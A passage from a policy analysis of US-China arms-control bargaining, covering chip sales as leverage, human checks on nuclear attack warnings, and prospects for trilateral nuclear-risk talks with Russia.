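Concessions may also be unnecessary for the easiest rules. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in Lima each government announced something it already thought wise, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to say it. Concessions would make sense for a rule that puts an army at a disadvantage, such as requiring human approval of each strike in a fast war, but neither side could check whether the other was following that rule.

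Beijing has good reasons to doubt an American offer. The Trump administration has already reversed itself over Nvidia's H20, and its officials still disagree about chips. According to KJZZ, Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the sales as head of Nvidia, resigned in November. Congress could also restrict what Trump promised, and his successor could cancel it in 2029.

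Beijing may not want the chips on American terms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that the company could not sell China degraded chips because "they won't accept that", according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). China is trying to build its own chip industry, and accepting American chips in exchange for military restraint would give Washington a way to punish it later.

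The offer would lose value as China's own chips improved, and Trump and Bessent seem to disagree about how soon that will happen. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that the Chinese would then "make them themselves". Bessent said the same day that China was "probably many years behind". If Trump is right, American leverage is shrinking and any trade should come soon, but if Bessent is right, Washington can wait, as McGuire advises. The small number of H200 orders doesn't show which of them is right, because China may be confident in its own chips or may be putting up with worse ones.

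### Russia and the other nuclear powers

Trump met Xi alone in Shenzhen, then met him again with Putin. The three countries will hold dialogues on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks, according to a White House statement described in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

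China, the United States and Russia are unlikely to agree on warhead numbers soon. China has more than 600 warheads, the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, and Beijing wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits. A rule on use avoids this problem because a country can promise that people will check its attack warnings however many warheads it has.

Russia matters to such a promise even if it takes no part. The United States watches for Russian missiles as well as Chinese ones, and would hardly want a careful procedure for one country and a fast one for the other. The Pentagon would therefore consider how the rule affected its defences against Russia before agreeing to it with China. China would have to do the same for India, its nuclear-armed neighbour.

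An agreement on these questions doesn't need every nuclear power to sign at once. If American officers checked a false alarm about Chinese missiles more carefully, both countries would be safer whatever Russia did. The trade talks lack officials who work on nuclear weapons, and three-way talks with Russia could bring them in. But disputes over the war in Ukraine could then interrupt the talks too, and any of the three governments could walk out.
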